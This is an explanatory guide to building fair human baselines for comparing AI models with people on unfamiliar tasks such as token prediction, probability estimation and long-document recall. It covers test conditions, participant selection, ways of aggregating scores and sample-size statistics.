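# How to build fair human baselines for tasks people do not naturally perform

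## What a human baseline measures and why unfamiliar tasks distort it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 exam questions correctly and a class of law students averages 65. The human baseline is the students' 65%, and each student is a comparator, a person whose performance is included in the baseline. People who call a model "superhuman" or "human-level" at a task are usually comparing its score with a baseline like this one.

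Evaluators of AI systems need human baselines because a raw score means little on its own. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose rating a system by the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. They add that policymakers struggle to govern AI well without this kind of evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, quotes a group of AI scholars who blame "misguided policy decisions" on companies' habit of making sweeping claims based on narrow tests. Cognitive scientists instead use baselines to learn whether a model behaves like a mind. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to compare models with people and to specify which people, since psychology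 already relies too heavily on educated participants from rich democracies.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering, in which a person or model answers a question about an image. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people produced it.

For some tasks, a suitable population already exists. Translators translate for a living, and chess has many players whose strength is on record. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) cites an estimate that Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, may have played as many as 50,000 games in his life. A researcher who wants a baseline for Go still has to decide whose games to count, but the players already know how to play.

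An unnatural task is one that people do not perform in that form in ordinary life or work, so they come to it without practice. Guessing the second half of a word is an example. No human score exists for such a task until someone designs an experiment to produce one, and the designer's choices affect the score.

### Three tasks that nobody practises

Language models do next-token prediction all the time. A token is the unit of text a model predicts, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) gives the example of "carpet", which can be two tokens, "car" and "pet". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2.

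The simplest way to score this is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the single best guess is right: 3 correct guesses out of 10 make 30%. That measure ignores everything except the first choice. Log loss takes in more. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually came next,

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the predictor gave to the i-th correct token and N is the number of tokens. A predictor that gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 loses 1, 2 and 3 bits, so its log loss is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of that loss, here 2² = 4, which is the perplexity of someone choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

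People cannot write down 50,000 probabilities for each token as a language model does, as Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Experimenters instead ask them for one best guess, or for a judgement about which of two candidates is likelier. People do often guess what others are about to say, and psychologists measure this related skill with the cloze task, in which a participant completes a text such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____", an example in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). The share of people who supply a given word is its cloze probability, so if 20 of 40 people write "hive", its cloze probability is 0.5. But Nair and Oh stress that the task draws one considered word from each person, which may involve different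 mental processes from the fast, graded expectations people form as they read. The task also uses whole words, while a model's tokens can be parts of words, and fluent readers have no reason to practise predicting whether "car" will continue as "carpet".

The second task is probability estimation. A model produces probabilities as part of its normal operation, and it can also write "70%" when asked. A person has to convert a feeling of confidence into a number, and outside a few trades such as weather forecasting, hardly anyone does this with regular feedback. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, specialists answered the same questions, explained their reasoning and reported their confidence. About three quarters of them held doctorates. Their training prepared them for the chemistry or biology, but much less for judging whether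 they were 70% or 85% confident. Someone can know a field thoroughly and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state don't match how often the events happen. Of 100 events that a well-calibrated person rates at 70%, about 70 occur.

The third task is long-document recall, where models and people differ in what text they can consult. A model's context window is the text it can consult directly while it answers. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which is about 93,000 tokens long. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two models the full novel, followed by pairs of 50-word passages, and asked which passage in each pair came first. They asked the same question of members of the reading site Goodreads who had finished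 the book up to 30 days earlier.

The model and the human readers answer the same question under different conditions. The model has what Pink and colleagues describe as effectively lossless access to the earlier text, while human memory loses detail from the start. A reader who needed to know which scene came first would check the book. An earlier paper on the same task, *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (2024), tested 155 readers an average of 7.5 days after reading and reasonably describes their score as "a reference point (but not a performance ceiling)".

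### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists make a standard distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they show under one set of test conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that any comparison between people and machines needs it.

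A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker may get lost in "the cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale" because the sentence overloads working memory, even though its grammar is familiar. Firestone's best example is infants, who have some grasp of gravity but control their hands too poorly to show it. They drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when psychologists show them puppet shows in which objects rest on a surface or float in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating ones.

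Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a gap in ability is real. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not start to speak, but perhaps only because they lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair".

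Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without reference to knowledge, as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They note that competence and good performance can each occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a competent student panics and fails. They call whatever prevents a competent person from performing well "auxiliary factors", such as nerves or having to do a sum in one's head that would be easy with pen and paper.

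Both papers focus mostly on machines that fail for superficial reasons, but people are at least as likely to fail that way on an unnatural task. Somewhat like the infant, a first-time player of a token-guessing game knows more than they can show, because they have a lifetime of knowledge about English and only a clumsy way to express it.

"Human performance" on an unnatural task has no definite meaning until the amount of training is stated, because competence can grow with practice. In the digit-span task, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. The psychologists Chase and Ericsson trained one man on it for two years, and his span rose from 7 digits to more than 80. He had to build the skill that produced the second score, so it would be odd to call the first a distorted measurement of an ability he already had. Both scores are sound measurements of a human being, and a machine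 with a span of 40 is either far above the human level or at half of it, depending on which score is used. The amount of practice people had was also the main point of contention in a dispute over whether chimpanzees remember numerals better than humans do.

### What moves a score besides ability

A person's score depends on their ability, but also on whether they understood the instructions, how much they had practised, how hard they tried, how tired they were, what interface and outside help they had, and how much time they were allowed. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) discusses most of these factors and observes that the error can go in either direction. A test that requires participants to hold too much in memory gives an artificially low human score, while one that lets them draw on experience the machine never had can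 inflate it.

Misunderstanding is the easiest of these to overlook, because a confused participant still produces data. In one experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked participants how likely one token was compared with another and awarded points under a rule that made honest answers the best strategy. Some participants found the rule hard to follow, and the researchers acknowledge that if this kept them from giving their true odds, the experiment may have understated human ability. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for this reason.

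Effort and fatigue are hard to separate. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* reviews research on school and university testing, which has found that people answer less accurately, make less effort, and guess rapidly more often late in a test, even though the items are no harder. A model does not tire over a long test. The human decline could matter a good deal on a dull and unfamiliar task, and an average over the whole session conceals it.

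The best measurement of how the interface affects human accuracy comes from Kang and colleagues, who had people answer 960 image questions under four viewing conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before or after the image. Across the 100 online participants in the main study, accuracy ranged from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest, on questions where guessing gives 50%. On one of the ten sets of questions, the gap reached 24 points. When the original answer options were restored, giving people up to five choices instead of two, accuracy on those questions fell by a further 16 to 21 points. Looking at pictures is a very familiar task, and there is little reason to expect smaller effects when people are also learning what the task is.

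Time limits can also distort a baseline. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. People under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, whereas the paper's figure for human performance is 93.5%. In *LongBench v2* (2024), which uses much longer documents, experts could reply "I don't know the answer" after 15 minutes on a question, so their score partly reflects when they chose to stop.

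Outside help includes search engines, notes, colleagues and, increasingly, other AI systems. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, gave its 24 experts the same AI coding assistant that the models had but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. It also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. This preparation presumably raises the baseline, so readers need to know about it. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, disclose how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions.

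### Errors in both directions

These influences can change whether a model outperforms people. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image and saw the question afterwards. On the same questions, only 6 beat the people who read the question first and then took their time.

Almost any system can look superhuman when compared with a person working under a severe handicap. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests question answering over very large collections of text. Its human baseline is one expert, who answered 12 questions at each collection size with 90 minutes per question. At 128,000 tokens, the expert got 75% right and a language model got 66.7%. At 4 million and 10 million tokens, the expert got nothing right, while an AI agent with a memory system got 25% and 16.7% (three questions and two). *CorpusQA* calls the task "demonstrably superhuman". But 4 million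 tokens are roughly three million words, which would take a person about 200 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the expert had time to read less than 1% of the text. The expert's zero scores therefore reflect reading speed and do not show what an analyst could do with a search tool and a month.

The opposite mistake is to compare a nonhuman with an inflated picture of human competence, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation." In a 2020 presentation, for example, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity on next-token prediction at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which made the model look clearly worse than people. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 paper whose participants had rated sentences from 0 to 3 for how human they seemed, without predicting any tokens. The researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it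 far beyond the data to estimate human perplexity. When Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict tokens, the people did worse than even small models.

Human participants can also have an unfair advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often get instructions and practice trials while the models they are compared with get neither. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which this changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people outdid language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen reran the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

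## Deciding what the comparison must hold equal

Lampinen removed one difference between the people and the models by adding worked examples to the models' prompt, but many others remained. The people still had to read with their eyes, got tired, and had read far less text in their lives. Nobody could remove all of these differences, and most purposes don't require it. Which ones matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, so the first step in building a baseline is to write that conclusion down in one sentence before testing anyone.

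### Four claims a baseline can support

"The model is better than people at this" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The most modest claim is that the model scores higher than people when each works in its normal way. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a model catches more misprints than the staff proofreaders. Both need the same pages, definition of a misprint and scoring. The pages must also be new to both, because a model whose training data included the corrected edition could score well by recalling it and then do worse on the next manuscript. Nearly everything else can differ. The proofreaders keep their dictionaries and work at their usual pace, the model takes in the text as tokens, and each gets the instructions and examples it would have on the job.

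A claim about ability goes further, since it means that the model can do something people can't, or the reverse. A low score supports such a claim only if the researcher has ruled out other explanations for the score. Both sides therefore need instructions they understand, comparable worked examples and practice, enough time, and an answer format they can use. If one side has a tool that does part of the job, the other should have it too. The input may take different forms as long as it carries the same information.

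The answer format is easy to get wrong. In the false-belief test, the test-taker has to predict where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while the person was away. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to possible continuations.

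Cognitive scientists often want to claim that a model works or errs as people do. A high score is no evidence for this and can even count against it. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can. A model may assign a high probability to a word that slows a reader down.

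To compare errors, the researcher has to match the conditions closely: the same items in the same order, with the same preceding text, instructions, time limit, answer options and penalty for each kind of mistake. Penalties matter because they affect which mistakes are worth risking. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, gives the example of a low-ranking animal that runs away at the faintest sign of anger in a dominant one. It will often run for nothing, but missing a real threat could kill it, so its false alarms reflect the stakes and don't show that it is bad at detecting anger. Prior exposure is the hardest condition to match, since no reader has seen as much text as a large model. Overall scores can differ, because a model can be more accurate than people and still make mistakes on the same items.

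Asking for explanations can also reveal differences that a comparison of answers alone would miss. Melanie Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models a set of puzzles called ConceptARC, a simpler version of a well-known test, ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that when they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended concept.

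Employers mostly want to know whether a model could replace a person in a given amount of time. To test this, both must deliver the same product to the same standard, though their methods can differ. The researcher also has to count everything that goes into the product, including the hours someone spends checking the model's work. Soon after a 2024 contest offered a prize for 85% accuracy on ARC, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on a comparable set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated computing cost of close to $5,000 per puzzle. Despite the impressive score, hardly anyone would have used the model in place of a person at that price.

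### Identical materials or an equal chance

Researchers who agree on the claim can still disagree about what counts as fair. Some want to give people and the model identical materials, as a standard experimental control. If people see a picture and the model gets a list of digits, a difference in score could come from the format, and no statistical analysis can determine afterwards whether it did. Others want each side to have an equal chance to show its ability, even if the materials must differ. In their view, a test designed for one side tends to favour that side, and giving it unchanged to the other preserves the advantage.

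ARC is a good example because François Chollet designed it to allow fair comparisons between people and AI. People see coloured grids. The successful AI systems receive each grid as an array of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on, because no model was doing well from the images when Mitchell gave the talk in late 2025. Using digits is reasonable if the aim is an equal chance, since it lets a system with poor vision show whether it can reason. It is also reasonable to object that the materials should be identical, and that the models therefore never solved the puzzle that people solved. The digits also add information, because they have an order that the colours lack, so a model can find patterns in the array that are absent from the picture. Anyone who changes the materials has to check whether the new version adds information in this way.

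Psychologists who compare apes with children have argued about the same problem for decades. The primatologist Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), objected that most claims about uniquely human abilities came from comparing white middle-class Westerners with captive chimpanzees. Buckner summarises the systematic biases Boesch found in the experiments: children had a parent nearby, handled familiar materials and worked with members of their own species, while the apes had none of these advantages.

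Identical materials can cause some of these inequalities. A human experimenter is the same species as a child but not a chimpanzee, and a plastic box may be familiar to the child but new to the chimpanzee. To make the situation equally familiar to both, the researcher would have to use different experimenters or objects for each.

The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied to Boesch in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), arguing that experiments already controlled for most of these problems and that valid comparisons between species are difficult but possible. One way to control for a handicap is to keep it constant across an easy and a hard problem. If a chimpanzee solves the easy problem but fails the hard one with the same human and the same objects, the human and the objects can't be the whole explanation. The same check works for people on an unnatural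 task. A few items with obvious answers, presented in the same interface, will show whether participants can operate it.

Tomasello (2018) later granted that "of course" the methods for children and apes had not been identical. Early tests mostly gave negative results for apes, and almost all of them required the ape to cooperate with an experimenter, usually by communicating. For example, a person would point to hidden food, and the apes failed to use the cue whether or not that person knew where the food was. Apes do better in competitive tests, where, according to Buckner, even sceptics accept that chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what other chimpanzees can see. An experimenter who gave children and apes the same pointing test would not have discovered this. Boesch (2020) therefore asks for tests that resemble the settings in which an animal's cognition evolved.

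The equal-chance view also has a weakness, because a researcher can keep adjusting the materials until the favoured side does well. The remedy is to decide on the adjustments before collecting the main data and to put equal effort into finding a good format for each side.

### The dispute over next-token prediction

A similar argument arose on the forum LessWrong under *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a post by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence that was an early version of the token study by Shlegeris and colleagues. A commenter named Jacob objected that the people and the models had not done the same task. The model received the text directly, while the people had to read a screen, reason about what they had read, turn the result into a choice and operate a mouse, all with very little practice. Jacob wrote that a valid contest would require connecting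 the model to a robot that watches the same screen and moves the same mouse, and that an ordinary language model would then score zero.

Another commenter, Jay, answered that the comparison "doesn't require a fair fight". Jay granted that people would win easily if models were limited to human senses and human amounts of data and computing power, but saw no reason to impose those limits in the test because nobody will impose them in real use. A calculator, which has no neurons and receives its numbers directly from the user, would lose a "valid" arithmetic contest if it had to read or hear the question, but people still rely on calculators. Jay's one exception was a model that had memorised a small body of text and failed on everything else, which would not count as better than people because it would fail in real use.

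The calculator is a useful test of both positions. Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a calculator adds more reliably than a person. Jacob's rule gives an absurd answer, because the accountant will always be there to press the keys. Now suppose a schoolchild loses to the calculator because the child only learned binary that morning and has to enter every answer in it. The calculator still wins by Jay's rule, but nobody should conclude anything about the child's arithmetic. People who guess tokens are in roughly the child's position. Fabien Roger, one of the study's authors, later reported in the same thread that trouble with tokenization (splitting text into tokens) was a big reason for the low human scores.

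Jay eventually concluded that the two of them meant different things by "outperform" and that both meanings are legitimate, which seems right. Jay was defending a claim about scores and about replacing people, while Jacob was disputing a claim about ability. The calculator analogy is weaker than it looks, because accountants want sums and hardly anyone wants token guesses. Jay agreed that guessing tokens has no commercial value in itself but said that proofreading does. Jacob replied that some good proofreaders would do terribly at the token game, so a low score is a poor guide to proofreading skill.

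Another commenter objected that Jacob's standard would rule out every comparison between people and AI, including the one everybody accepts for AlphaGo, which never had to recognise a board through a camera or pick up a stone. Jacob answered that at least some people have trained at Go for years. This is a good answer, but it shifts the complaint from eyes and hands to practice, which an experimenter can provide.

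Jacob went further and claimed that the human brain probably predicts words at least as well as the models of the time. Jacob argued that the brain learns by predicting sensory input, and that language skills grow out of this. Since people were better than GPT-3 at reading, writing and mathematics, they must also be better at the underlying prediction. Newer models have removed much of the human lead on which this argument depends. Another commenter pointed out a gap that was there from the start. Perplexity depends heavily on exact wording, such as which of several equivalent phrases a writer will choose, and people have little reason to care about that, so a reader could understand a text far better than a model and still be worse at predicting its tokens.

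Buck and colleagues defended their study on narrower grounds against another critic, Matthew Barnett, who thought a model should count as human-level when a judge can no longer tell long stretches of its text from human writing. Barnett argued that most people would call a robot trained to imitate tennis players human-level when it plays as well as a person, whether or not it can predict an expert's next muscle movement. Buck and colleagues replied that they had set out to compare people and models on the metric that training optimises, because a model far above human level at that task probably contains abstractions that people can't easily understand. Barnett accepted that the measure suited this goal, but thought readers would take the phrase "wildly superhuman at language modeling" to mean much more. Stating the claim in one sentence at the top of the post would have prevented a good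 part of the argument.

A commenter named Rohin pointed out a problem with Barnett's alternative. If the task is to produce articles like Rohin's, then Rohin is the best performer by definition, and no AI system can do better. A test that uses human output as the answer key can show at most that a model matches the humans.

### Double standards in reading the results

A researcher can match every condition and still judge people and models by different standards. Buckner calls it anthropofabulation when someone defines a vague term, such as "memory", so that only human-level performance qualifies, and also exaggerates how well people typically perform. Most people would fail the resulting standard most of the time. For example, some sceptics denied that animals have episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through, because they thought it required replaying the past in the mind.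 But human remembering is largely reconstruction, and people regularly remember things that never happened. Comparing a model's recall of a novel with that of an imaginary reader who can replay the whole book would repeat the mistake.

Buckner takes the corrective from the philosopher David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. In practice, this means being equally sceptical about people and models. A researcher who attributes participants' errors to tiredness should also ask whether the model's errors come from the format of the prompt. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how tests of grammar can go wrong when critics expect near-perfect performance from a network before they credit it with competence, but disregard the slips that people make. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*,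 Buckner complains that AI researchers examine the machine's performance sceptically but pay little attention to how the human equivalent was selected and scored.

Testing a different group of humans can overturn a conclusion. Povinelli and colleagues found that six-year-old chimpanzees could locate a hidden reward by using cues directed above the target, and interpreted this as a sign of inferior cognition. David Leavens, a psychologist at Sussex, and his students doubted this interpretation and gave the task to university students. According to the University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths*, the university students used the cues as easily as the chimpanzees had. Leavens's group concluded from this and similar tests that earlier researchers had mistaken a difference in stage of life for a difference between species.

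Millière and Rathkopf identify two neglected forms of a related error, anthropocentric bias, in the evaluation of language models. Evaluators may overlook auxiliary factors that contributed to a model's failure, or they may dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently. Suppose a reader works out which of two scenes came first from the gist of the plot, while a model uses the exact text. This difference refutes the claim that the model remembers as people do, but it is no reason to deny that the model can put the scenes in order. The opposite error, anthropomorphism, is to credit a model with human traits too easily, for example by assuming that a model with a human-level score used a human method.

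### Matching choices for the three tasks

The table pairs each claim with what the researcher should match and what may differ, then gives the main choice for each task.

| Claim | Match / may differ | Predicting the next token | Estimating probabilities | Recalling a long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores higher in normal use | **Match:** unseen items, scoring. **May differ:** tools, time, general experience, form of input | Same passages and same measure; people read words, the model reads tokens | Same questions, same cut-off date for information, same scoring rule | Same document and questions; each side consults the text as it normally would |
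| The model has an ability that people lack, or the reverse | **Match:** information, practice, examples, access to tools; clear instructions, enough time and a usable answer format for each. **May differ:** form of input | Teach people how text splits into tokens, or have both sides predict whole words | Teach people the probability scale with feedback; give the model worked examples | Give both sides access to the text, or neither |
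| The model works or errs as people do | **Match:** items, order, context, instructions, time, answer options, penalties and, as far as possible, prior exposure. **May differ:** overall score | Compare which words each side finds hard to predict | Compare where each side is too confident or not confident enough | Compare which scenes each side puts in the wrong order |
| The model could replace a person at a given cost in time | **Match:** finished product, standard of quality, full count of time and money. **May differ:** method, tools, instructions | Test a product that someone wants, such as text completion, because few people need token guesses | Same forecasts by the same deadline; count research and checking | Same answers about the document; count reading and checking |

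## Choosing participants and whose score counts

Once the researcher has matched the conditions, they still have to decide who takes the test and how to combine many people's answers into one number. Everyone is a beginner at an unnatural task, but beginners differ in vocabulary, education, patience and ease with computers.

### Where to find comparators

A representative sample is the natural choice for a claim about people in general. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing their ten mental faculties on a sample that matches the demographics of the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will handle real work, which draws on knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and develop fully only as adults.

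This design supports a statement such as "the model predicts the next word better than 90% of adults who finished secondary school". It is much weaker evidence that the model beats the best people, since a sample of 200 adults may not include any professional editors. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human capabilities.

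Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), are cheaper and quicker to recruit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 424 of them to study whether people and a model do better together than apart. The workers came from a Prolific pool with experience of evaluating AI, and they had to be fluent in English and have an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier jobs. These filters help get careful answers, but the resulting baseline describes experienced online workers, not adults at large or experts. The workers averaged 38.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts could have given very different results.

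A researcher can also recruit people with a related skill. For its computational biology tasks, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) required comparators to have a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. The researchers checked their CVs. For token prediction, a researcher might recruit copy editors or crossword solvers, and for probability estimation, weather forecasters. But a related skill may not carry over to the task, as Jacob pointed out about proofreaders. A pilot with ten editors and ten other people would give an early indication of whether it does.

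The most demanding option is to look for top performers. *TasteVal* recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford and had research experience directly related to their task. At least two specialists attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same computing and time budgets as the models. The best attempt on each task became the baseline.

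A model that beats this baseline has beaten a strong specialist's good attempt, which is useful evidence about whether it could do such a specialist's job. The result isn't evidence about adults in general, most of whom couldn't begin the task. A model that loses to the baseline may still be at least as good as a typical specialist, because *TasteVal* compares a model's average over six runs with the best of about three human attempts.

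The two recommendations suit different claims. Burnell and colleagues want to place a system within the human population, while *TasteVal* tests whether a model can outdo the people who would otherwise do the research. For an unnatural task such as guessing tokens, there is no list of top performers to invite, so a researcher taking the second approach has to test many people first and then invite the best ones back.

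Reporting several groups separately lets readers pick the one that fits their question. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers for *AwarenessBench*, a test of abilities such as judging one's own knowledge and understanding other people. The groups averaged 62.7, 65.8 and 66.7 out of 100. The best model scored 66.8, which was above all three averages but only 0.1 points above the engineers'. The groups' average ages were 17, 23 and 28, so the study covers a range of education levels but only a narrow range of ages.

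### Three human levels from the same answers

Suppose five people answer ten questions about which of two words came next in a text. The data are invented, and a 1 marks a correct answer.

| Person | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
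| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Ema | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

The average score is 60%, the best individual score is Ana's 80%, and the pooled score, which combines everyone's answers by majority vote, is 90%. A model that scores 70% is above the human level by the first measure and below it by the other two. The average describes the typical person in the group, the best score gives some idea of what a person can achieve, and the pooled score shows what the group could do as a committee.

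The choice also matters in real data. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people averaged 43.5% individually, while a majority vote among three of them got 49.9% on the same questions. Voting can help even when the average person is usually wrong, because wrong answers often scatter over several options, so two people who agree are more likely to be right. It works less well when most people make the same mistake. Voting lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 42.2% on yes-or-no questions about whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously in one set of transcripts.

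The model in that study scored 68.9%. This was a pooled score, because Xu and colleagues took the most common of the model's 20 answers to each question. The model scored 19 points above the pooled human score and 25 points above the average person. The comparison with the pooled human score is fairer because both sides benefit from voting.

The best individual score has a different problem, which is luck. If 20 people each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, the best score among them on a 50-question test will be about 73% on average. With 100 such people, it will be about 77%. A best score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how many people took the test. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of questions to find the best people and a fresh set to score them.

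Taking the best answer to each question separately inflates the result even more. For each question in the table, at least one person answered correctly, so this method gives a "human level" of 100%. Five people answering by coin toss would score about 97% by the same method.

*TasteVal* also takes the best attempt per task, but the danger is smaller there because only about three people attempted each task, and random guessing won't produce a good solution when the median attempt takes 67 hours. Still, human results varied widely, so a fourth or fifth specialist could have raised the best score. The best model reached the experts' level with 2.3 times their compute efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The researchers calculated that interval by resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' results fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which experts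 they happened to recruit. Burnell and colleagues prefer percentiles to the sample maximum partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

### How many people and how many questions

Studies of text prediction have used anywhere from one subject, in Claude Shannon's experiment, to 683, in a later repeat. The right number depends on how much people differ in ability and how much questions differ in difficulty.

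Suppose 25 people answer the same 40 questions. They average 60%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of people to another, is 12/√25 = 2.4 points. For a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.06 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from 55% to 65%.

This interval takes the 40 questions as given. If the researcher wants to draw conclusions about all similar questions, the choice of questions matters as well:

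standard error = √(s²/P + d²/Q),

where s is the standard deviation of people's scores, P is the number of people, d is the standard deviation of the questions' difficulty and Q is the number of questions. Difficulty here means the percentage of people who would answer a question correctly. If d is 20 points, the standard error is √(144/25 + 400/40), or about 4 points, and the interval widens to roughly 52% to 68%. Recruiting another 25 people would only narrow it from 8 points either side to 7. No number of people could get it below 6, because there would still be only 40 questions.

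Researchers often mistakenly treat the 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 unrelated people and questions, which gives far too narrow an interval, 57% to 63%. But if the model answers the same questions, researchers can compare it with the humans question by question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

The kind of score also determines how to divide the questions among participants. An average needs many people and many questions, but each person needs to answer only a few. Xu and colleagues had people answer about 18 questions each out of 1,886, and collected three to five answers per question. That is enough for a majority vote, but it would be a poor way to find the best individual, because 18 questions are too few to judge one person and everyone saw a different selection. Short tests also distort percentiles, because luck affects each score more and makes people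 look more different than they are. Li and colleagues had everyone in a group spend up to five hours answering the same 153 questions, chosen from 14,381 to keep a similar mix of difficulty.

Small pilots can also mislead. Li and colleagues gave people a fixed score of 100% on two abilities because all three participants in their pilot had answered every question correctly. Even if one person in ten would make mistakes, three people would all get perfect scores 73% of the time.

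*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to set the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how likely a study is to detect a difference of a given size. Xu and colleagues used simulations to do this. Based on an earlier study, they found that 250 questions would give them a 90% chance of detecting the expected gap between people and AI, and that they would need 1,500 to detect the expected benefit of combining the two. They used more than 1,500, but the benefit they measured was only 0.4 points, and they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. Their result therefore can't distinguish a small benefit from none. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also warns that when people rate AI outputs, an inconclusive result often means that there were too few judgements, not that the models are equally good. Few evaluators seem to do such calculations. *Measuring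 what Matters* (2025) reports that only 16% of the AI benchmarks it reviewed included any statistical testing.

### Screening out carelessness and keeping the slow

Some participants click through without reading, and their answers would lower the baseline without reflecting their ability. Attention checks are easy questions or instructions that anyone who is reading will get right. Good checks don't require the skill being tested, so failing one suggests inattention rather than difficulty with the task. Xu and colleagues spread three checks through each session and excluded four of their 424 participants.

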